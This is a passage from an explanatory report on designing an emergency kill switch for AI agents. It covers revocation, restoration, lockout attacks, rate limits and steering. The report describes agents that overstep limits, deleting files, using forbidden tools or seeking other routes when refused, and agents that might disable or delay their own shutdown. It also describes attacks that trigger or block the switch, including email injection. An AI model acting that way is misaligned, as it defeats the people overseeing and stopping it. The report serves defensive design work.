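The business figures above assume that a business would lose no more than Ruth in a real emergency, which is unlikely. If its *L* and *H* are ten times hers, the light check costs $670 a year and the strong one $1,202, even with *C* at $100,000. The better check for a business therefore depends on how much it would lose by stopping its agents wrongly compared with stopping them late, not just on how valuable the agents are.

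The abusive partner changes the result in the other direction. If he tries once a year and passes the light check nine times in ten, that check costs Ruth $187 a year, even when each false activation costs only $200. The off-only code costs about $33 a year if he gets past it 2% of the time. The model treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a light check will probably attract more attempts, because people are more likely to try a switch they expect to work.

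The formula doesn't include Ruth's own mistakes. Proof of identity does little to prevent those mistakes, because she passes any identity check. A confirmation screen would help more.

The cost of a false activation also depends on how long it lasts. A business that loses $2,000 an hour without its agents would lose $100,000 in 50 hours, which is less than the time between Friday evening and Monday morning. If the owner could restore the agents in two hours, *C* would fall to $4,000 and the light check would cost about $31 a year. She would still need to give strong proof of her identity, but she could do so within minutes by fetching a security key from a safe, instead of waiting, possibly for days, for a branch to open.

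### Suspending permissions and replacing credentials

Most of the agents Ruth stops may be harmless, and she may have pressed the switch by mistake, so services should at first only suspend her agents' permissions. But they should revoke all the agents' tokens immediately and issue new ones to any agent she restores. If they only suspended a token that a thief had copied, lifting the suspension would make his copy work again. OCBC staff follow the same pattern when they replace compromised cards and then reinstate the customer's earlier payment arrangements.

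Some credentials, such as a deleted API key, can't be restored. When a customer activates its kill switch, DBS permanently closes any card they have added to a digital wallet such as Apple Pay, so even a brief false activation means replacing the card. A switch with irreversible effects should list them on the confirmation screen, because a user who believes that everything is reversible will activate it too readily.

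A suspension should also become a permanent revocation if nobody lifts it. With a limit of 30 days, for instance, Ruth would have time to investigate, and an agent she had forgotten about would lose its permission for good. A warning a few days before the limit would give her a chance to keep an agent that she uses only for her yearly tax return.

### Restoring one agent at a time

A single button that restored everything would also restore the agent that caused the trouble. Ruth should bring agents back one at a time, starting with those that can do the least harm. She might start with the calendar agent, after checking the log to find out who moved the meeting. The agent that pays by card should come last, perhaps with a lower spending cap.

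Before restoring anything, she should check whether an agent or a thief has changed her accounts. A rule that forwards her mail to a stranger keeps working after every agent has stopped, and a new recovery address could let the thief back in. Sub-agents should stay off until she restores the agent that uses them, and then they should receive only the permissions that agent still has.

Restoring an agent should not restart its old jobs. If it was about to buy concert tickets on Tuesday and Ruth restores it on Friday, the purchase may no longer make sense. Khan also found in tests that some frameworks repeat an action when they resume. Under Zhu and Wang's design, a restored agent should receive a grant with a new version number, and the fences against the old version should stay in place.

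### A factor the agent cannot reach

Proof of identity usually comes from something a person knows, has or is, and each kind is called a factor. To switch her agents back on, Ruth needs a factor that none of them can use or copy. That excludes most of the usual ones. An agent that read her mailbox might still be able to read codes sent there if the revocation hasn't taken effect. An agent that controlled her phone could read text messages and might have recorded her PIN. Anything that operates her browser can use a password saved in it.

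A physical security key with a button is better, because software can't press it. However, an agent in the browser could start the restoration when Ruth expects to use the key for something else, and she might press the button without noticing what she was approving. The request should therefore appear on a second device that no agent controls, showing the agent's name and the permissions it will regain. If she has only one device, she could restart it with all agents disabled and approve the request then.

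Visiting a branch achieves the same separation. BNZ, a New Zealand bank, requires a visit before it restores customers' online access, although their cards and scheduled payments keep working in the meantime. Ruth's mail provider and code host have no branches, and a visit is hard for someone who is ill, abroad or living with a partner who keeps her passport. A service without branches could post a code to the user's home, but this would take days and fail if a partner opened the user's mail.

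A waiting period gives the real user time to object to a restoration she didn't request. It works only if she hears about the request, so the notice must go somewhere the agent can't delete it. An hour's wait might be excessive for a calendar agent but seems acceptable for a payment agent, unless a business depends on that agent.

### Trusted contacts

Ruth could also name people in advance who can help when she has lost her other means of proof. A trusted contact might activate the switch for her while she is in hospital, or confirm to a service that a request to restore her agents comes from her. The contact shouldn't be able to choose which agents to restore or see what the agents do.

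India's draft rules contain a detailed version of this idea for payments. A customer could ask her bank to require a trusted person's approval for transfers above an amount she sets. Panda describes the conditions:

- The trusted person must be an adult, and the bank must verify his identity.
- His mobile number must differ from the one linked to the customer's account.
- He has an hour to approve a transfer, and if he doesn't respond, the bank rejects it.
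- He can't see the customer's balance or make payments from her account.
- Any change of trusted person takes effect only after 24 hours, and the bank must first notify both the customer and the person she is removing.

Most of these rules would suit a kill switch. A separate phone number prevents a thief with Ruth's phone from acting as her contact. If the contact doesn't respond, her agents stay off. The 24-hour wait prevents a thief from naming an accomplice as her contact and restoring the agents the same evening.

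Whether to notify the outgoing contact is harder to judge. If a fraudster has persuaded a customer to remove her daughter as a contact, notifying the daughter protects the customer. But if the contact is an abusive partner, the notice tells him that she is trying to get free of him. A service could let Ruth remove a contact without notice after she has proved her identity in person, though her missing passport would again be a problem.

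Naming several contacts reduces the damage that any one of them can do. Suppose Ruth names three people and two must agree before her agents return. If a fraudster has an independent 5% chance of fooling each of them, he fools at least two about 0.7% of the time. If she can reach each of them 90% of the time, she reaches at least two about 97% of the time. But three members of one family may believe the same false story, so she would do better to choose people who don't all know each other. One contact should be enough to switch agents off, since a mistaken stop usually does Ruth less harm than a delayed one.

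### Break-glass accounts

A kill switch can lock out the people who need to repair the damage. If a company's switch ends every session at its identity provider, as Parecki's draft command would, and an agent has already changed the administrators' recovery details, nobody can sign in to investigate or restore the company's systems.

Companies prepare for such lockouts with "break-glass" accounts, named after the glass that covers a fire alarm. These are administrator accounts that nobody uses in normal work. The company keeps their credentials offline, for instance as security keys in two separate safes, and every sign-in alerts several people. A break-glass account helps here only if the switch cannot disable it and it does not depend on the identity provider that the switch shuts down.

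An account that the switch can't disable is also an attractive target and could become another gap like the Giro link at POSB. It should belong to a person, and no agent should be able to read its credentials or hold a token issued through it. The company might also require two people to open the safe. This takes longer, but the agents are already off, so the delay no longer adds to the original loss.

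Ruth's equivalent could be much simpler. She could keep a second security key and a sheet of recovery codes at her sister's house, with no copy of the codes in her email or her phone's photos. Once a year she should check that they still work by signing in with them on a device that no agent uses, because a service may have changed its rules since she put them away.

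## Rate limits, false activations and attacks on the switch

An attacker who can activate a global kill switch can halt the work of a person or a company without breaking into any of their accounts. An attacker could also keep the switch from working when Ruth needs it by using up its limits, for instance by entering wrong codes until it stops accepting any. An agent might do this too. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether agents that escape their restrictions could also turn off a kill switch. If enough wrong codes disable the switch, an agent would only need to reach the page where Ruth enters her code.

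Parecki warns in the Global Token Revocation draft that anyone who can send the revocation command can mount a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unusable for the people entitled to it, because the command logs a user out everywhere. He says the hub's token should carry a single scope that permits only revocation commands, and no other kind of token should include that scope.

Under these rules, a thief can't activate the switch with Ruth's mail token. A thief with the hub's credential can't read anybody's mail, but he can still cut off everyone who signs in through that hub. Parecki expects such an attack to show up in audit logs because many users would lose their tokens in a short time, but the logs would reveal it only after those tokens were lost. A service could pause revocations after 100 users in a minute until a person checks. However, a break-in at a large company would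 also produce a burst of revocations, and the pause would leave the intruder's tokens working.

GitHub lets anyone who finds someone else's personal access token submit it for revocation without signing in. It accepts 60 such requests an hour, each with up to 1,000 tokens. It notifies the token's owner, but can't reactivate a revoked token. Accepting these requests without a sign-in is fairly safe because the caller must already have the token, and a malicious caller could do more harm by using it. A global switch lacks this protection if its command identifies Ruth by her email address, which many people know.

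### Four limits with different purposes

A rate limit caps how often something can happen. A kill switch may need up to four rate limits, and a designer who treats them as one setting can easily block the wrong thing.

| Limit on | What it prevents | How it can block a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at the user's identity | An impostor tries codes until one works | Somebody else uses up the guesses, and the switch refuses the user |
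| Successful activations | Somebody with a stolen code stops the agents again and again | Earlier activations use up the allowance |
| Attempts to restore access | A thief or an agent guesses its way back in | Agents that the user depends on stay off |
| Revocation calls to each service | A flood of calls overloads the service | Calls wait in a queue while the tokens still work |

A limit on successful activations is the hardest to justify. Suppose Ruth's switch works once a day. A thief has her off-only code, the printed code that can stop her agents but not restart them, and uses it in the morning. She restores her agents at noon. In the afternoon he starts spending with a token he stole from one of them, and she can't use the switch to stop him until the next day.

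Pressing the switch again harms Ruth only if she has restored something since the last press, so the switch needn't count presses made while the agents are already off. If she has restored something, she can replace the stolen code, which solves the problem without limiting how often she may use the switch. The switch should give her the new code before it cancels the old one, or she could be left without a code.

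Failed attempts to restore agents should never count toward the shut-off's limit on failed attempts. If both used the same password and counter, a thief who tried to restore the agents could lock the password that Ruth needs to stop them. With separate passwords and counters, he can at worst keep her agents off for longer. That delay still matters to a business, or to someone who relies on an agent to read documents aloud.

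### How account lockout becomes an attack

Many websites lock an account after a few failed logins to stop people from guessing the password. An attacker who knows only a user's username can therefore lock her out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. One user of ARIN, the registry that allocates internet addresses in North America, complained that its website locked accounts after five failures and called this "a fairly trivial denial of service attack". MITRE's *Brute Force Mitigation*, a now-retired entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, warns that too strict a policy could lock every account in an organization.

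The US standards agency NIST accounts for this danger in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which allow no more than 100 consecutive failures with one authenticator on one account. An authenticator is whatever the user signs in with, such as a password or a device that generates codes. After 100 failures, the service must disable the authenticator, and the user has to link it to her account again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Agencies may set a lower limit.

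NIST also suggests ways to make it harder for an attacker to lock out the real user:

- The service can require a test that is difficult for automated programs before each attempt.
- It can impose a wait after each failure that grows from 30 seconds to as much as an hour.
- It can check whether the network address, location, timing and browser are typical of the user.

These suggestions suit an ordinary login, but each could fail Ruth in an emergency. If an attacker has raised the wait between attempts to an hour, her agents could spend $12,000 before she can try again. If she is using a borrowed phone in an unfamiliar place, she would match her usual login pattern less closely than an agent on her own laptop does.

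Failed attempts can also build up on a switch that is rarely used. NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures once the user signs in successfully, which most people do every few days, but Ruth might not use her off-only code for ten years. Someone who entered two wrong codes a week would reach 100 failures in under a year, and Ruth would not learn that her code had stopped working until she needed it. The switch should therefore warn her about failed attempts and let old ones drop out of the count.

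Temporary lockouts do less damage. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, which reproduces a rule from NIST's catalogue of security controls, explains that automatic lockouts usually end after a set period because of the risk of denial of service. Limiting failures per hour has a similar effect, but gives a patient attacker more guesses. An older standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, permits up to 100 failures an hour on one account (*2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*). At that rate, an attacker could try 876,000 codes in a year, or nearly 88% of all six-digit codes, if nobody noticed and the code never changed.

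A longer code avoids most of this trouble. For a device that generates one-time codes without first asking for a password or fingerprint, NIST requires a limit on failed attempts only if the code is shorter than 64 bits. A random 20-digit code is longer than that. Trying every possible code would take about three million years even at a million guesses a second, so a switch using one would not need to lock anyone out. But Ruth would have to type 20 digits correctly while she is frightened. Printing them in groups of four would help, as would a QR code that a borrowed phone can scan.

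NIST has a separate rule for lost devices, which is closer to a kill switch. When a user reports even a suspicion that her physical authenticator has been lost, stolen or copied, the service must have a way to invalidate it immediately.

### Sending a thousand revocations

Limits on revocation calls matter once the switch has accepted Ruth's request. Suppose her agents hold 25 tokens at each of 40 services. *Last Call* (IETF, 2013) describes the older OAuth revocation standard, in which a request names one token and may also invalidate others from the same grant. If each token came from a separate grant, the hub has to make 40 × 25 = 1,000 calls.

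If the hub sends all 1,000 calls through one outlet at 10 calls a second, the last leaves after 100 seconds. If it instead sends 10 calls a second to each of the 40 services in parallel, each service receives its 25 calls in 2.5 seconds. Parecki's draft needs only one request for each user at each service, which is 40 calls in total.

The difference is much larger if 1,000 users with the same number of tokens press their switches at once, perhaps after news of a break-in at a popular agent company:

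| How the hub sends the calls | Calls per user | Last call leaves, for Ruth alone | Last call leaves, for 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per token, through one outlet | 1,000 | 100 seconds | Nearly 28 hours |
| One per token, to all services in parallel | 1,000 | 2.5 seconds | About 42 minutes |
| One per user per service, through one outlet | 40 | 4 seconds | About 67 minutes |
| One per user per service, in parallel | 40 | Almost immediately | 100 seconds |

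These times cover only the sending. Each service then takes its own time to start refusing the agents.

The order of the calls also matters. Sending the payment service's 25 calls first would take 2.5 seconds. If they went last in the 100-second queue, Ruth's agents could spend another $333 before they were sent. When many users trigger the switch at once, the hub could send everyone's payment revocations before anyone's calendar revocations.

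An attacker can delay revocation if the design handles tokens one by one. An agent that obtained 10,000 extra tokens would add 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to the single-outlet queue. With one command per user, extra tokens would not add calls, although the service would still have to find and revoke them. An attacker could also open thousands of accounts at the hub and activate all their switches just before he robs Ruth, so that her revocations wait behind his. The hub can prevent this by taking calls from each user in turn instead of in order of arrival.

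Services should also reserve some capacity for revocations. An agent that has gone wrong may be sending thousands of requests, and if the revocation has to compete with them, the agent can delay its own shutdown. Reserved capacity costs money, sits idle most of the time, and needs protection from attackers. A service can give each hub its own share, so that a flood sent with one hub's stolen credential doesn't delay revocations from the others.

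### Retries that don't undo the recovery

Some calls will fail, and the hub has to retry them. If each call has an independent 2% chance of failing, all 40 succeed on the first try only about 45% of the time, and 1,000 calls almost never all succeed. Retrying immediately adds traffic to a service that may have failed because it was overloaded. The usual practice is to wait a little longer after each failure and randomize the wait, so that calls that failed together aren't all retried at the same moment. For a payment service, the hub should keep the longest wait short, perhaps 30 seconds, because every extra minute costs Ruth money.

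A retry is safe only if receiving the command twice has the same effect as receiving it once. Suppose the calendar provider carries out the revocation but its reply gets lost, so the hub treats the call as failed and tries again ten minutes later. By then, Ruth has signed in and restored her calendar agent. Under Parecki's draft, the repeated command would revoke her new tokens and log her out again.

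The draft's protection against replayed commands doesn't prevent this. Each signed statement works only once, so the hub has to sign a new one for each retry, and the server treats it as a new command. If the command included the time when Ruth pressed the switch, the server could revoke only the tokens it issued before then and any later tokens obtained with them. The draft's command body has room only for the user's identity, so a future version would have to add the time.

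### When everybody signs in again

After a command of the kind Parecki describes, the server must make each user sign in before it issues new tokens. For one person this takes a minute. If a company revokes the access of 5,000 staff with three devices each, its identity provider faces 15,000 sign-ins. At five a second, the last person gets back in after 50 minutes, and people who try again while waiting make the queue longer. Mistyped passwords may also trigger lockouts.

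Security staff investigating the incident wait in the same sign-in queue as everyone else, as does any employee who has to sign in before she can report another agent. The company can let people in by group, starting with the investigators and others handling the incident, and keep the switch on a separate system that doesn't share the load. Programs that keep sending cancelled refresh tokens add to the traffic, so the server should reject those tokens before doing any resource-intensive work.

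A switch that withdraws only the agents' authority causes a much smaller surge, because people stay signed in. Restoring one agent at a time spreads out the surge that remains. This is a practical reason to distinguish agents from their users, besides Ruth's need to read her own mail.

### What four protective rules cost

**The switch should never throttle the first valid activation.** If Ruth proves her identity and her agents are on, the switch should act at once, whatever has happened on her account that day. An attacker then can't block her by using up her rate-limit allowance, but anyone who obtains her code can stop her agents at least once. The rule is too permissive for the hub's own credential, because a thief could use it to make a "first" activation for every user. A bulk command that affects more than a certain number of users should need a second person's approval, even though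 that may take several minutes.

**The switch should count failures by source as well as by account.** If a hundred wrong codes arrive from one network address, the switch can block that address and still accept Ruth's call from another. This protects her from a simple lockout attack, but determined attackers have many addresses. *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits*, a blog post by the security company Casco, describes an attack that made 107.9 million login attempts from 91.3 million addresses, or about 1.2 attempts from each. A limit on each address would have stopped very little of it. Ruth may also share an address with an attacker, because hotels and mobile networks often put many customers behind one. Counting by account catches a distributed attack but also lets an attacker lock Ruth out, so a long code remains the better defence.

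Casco recommends giving locked-out users a way around the limit, such as a secure link sent by email. For Ruth's switch, the link would have to go somewhere her agents can't reach.

**The switch should notify the user through a separate channel**, such as a second phone or a trusted contact. Ruth would then learn of an activation she didn't make and could begin restoring her agents sooner. She would also learn when somebody is entering wrong codes. She would start ignoring the notices if she got too many, and an attacker could trigger them deliberately, so the switch might combine failed attempts into one daily message. Fraudsters could also imitate the notices. A fake message saying that her agents had stopped, with a link to restore them, could trick her into handing over her strongest proof of identity. Real notices should contain no link and tell her to open the switch the way she normally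 does.

**The system should delay restoration, but not the shut-off.** A delay gives Ruth time to object to a restoration she didn't request, but it also prolongs every false activation. If restoration takes an hour, a prankster with her code can keep her agents off continuously with only about 24 activations a day. The delay is therefore tolerable only if she can replace a stolen code quickly, and a business may need a faster restoration process that requires two people.

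### Would people use it too often?

Even a perfectly secure switch could do harm if its owner pressed it whenever an agent did something odd. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the manual button as a last resort, which is why pressing it typically stops everything. In November 2026, the security company Check Point argued for using such a stop sparingly, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN.

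Check Point distinguishes an agent that an attacker has taken over from one that pursues its assigned task too stubbornly. When the stubborn agent meets an obstacle, it uses a tool it shouldn't, deletes files or fetches data without permission. Check Point considers this much more common, and argues that a full stop is usually the wrong response because it may leave a software migration half finished or a customer without an answer. People will look for ways around security controls that interrupt work too readily. After a few unnecessary stops, Ruth might leave her most useful agent off the switch's list.

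Check Point proposes steering such agents instead. A separate program compares each action an agent plans with the task its user gave it. The program allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and, where it can, offers the agent a safe alternative. In Check Point's laboratory experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and let agents finish their tasks nearly as often as they did with no safeguards. Check Point promotes this method, and its experiments didn't measure how a commercial product performs.

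Airlock Digital sells a tool of this kind for company-managed computers. The company claims that simply blocking an agent can make its behaviour riskier, because the agent looks for another way to reach its goal (Help Net Security, *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint*, 2026). The announcement includes no measurements to support this, but Santos-Grueiro found that refused agents turn to other routes when they have one.

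*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for steering. Its system tracks how data moves through an agent's work, checks each movement against written rules, and explains any violation to the agent so that it can choose a safer course. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than they did without a defence. Summers and colleagues tested their own system, and a perfect score on one benchmark doesn't mean it would stop every new attack. Still, the result suggests that safety need not interfere with useful work as much as a plain stop button does.

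Steering should reduce how often Ruth needs the switch, but it can't replace it. Steering works only on an agent whose actions pass through the steering program, and a thief with a copied token can act without one. Check Point accepts that a hijacked agent needs an immediate stop, and when Ruth finds the strange charge, she can't tell whether her agent is hijacked or stubborn.

Stopping one agent interrupts less work than stopping them all. JetStream Security says its switch can reversibly shut down one agent and leave the others running, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). But somebody has to know which agent to stop. When CrowdStrike launched a similar product in November, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part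 was "knowing which one to stop, in time". A user is better off suspending all the agents unless they know which one to stop, in which case stopping only that one is better.

Check Point also argues that the stop for a hijacked agent must be automatic, because people can't react at machine speed. A manual switch like Okta's avoids software false alarms but slows the response. An automatic trigger would also give attackers a new way to activate the switch. If any suspicious request shut down all of Ruth's agents, an attacker could cut them off by sending an email that gets one agent to make such a request. An automatic trigger should therefore suspend only the agent that set it off and alert Ruth, who can then decide whether to stop the rest.
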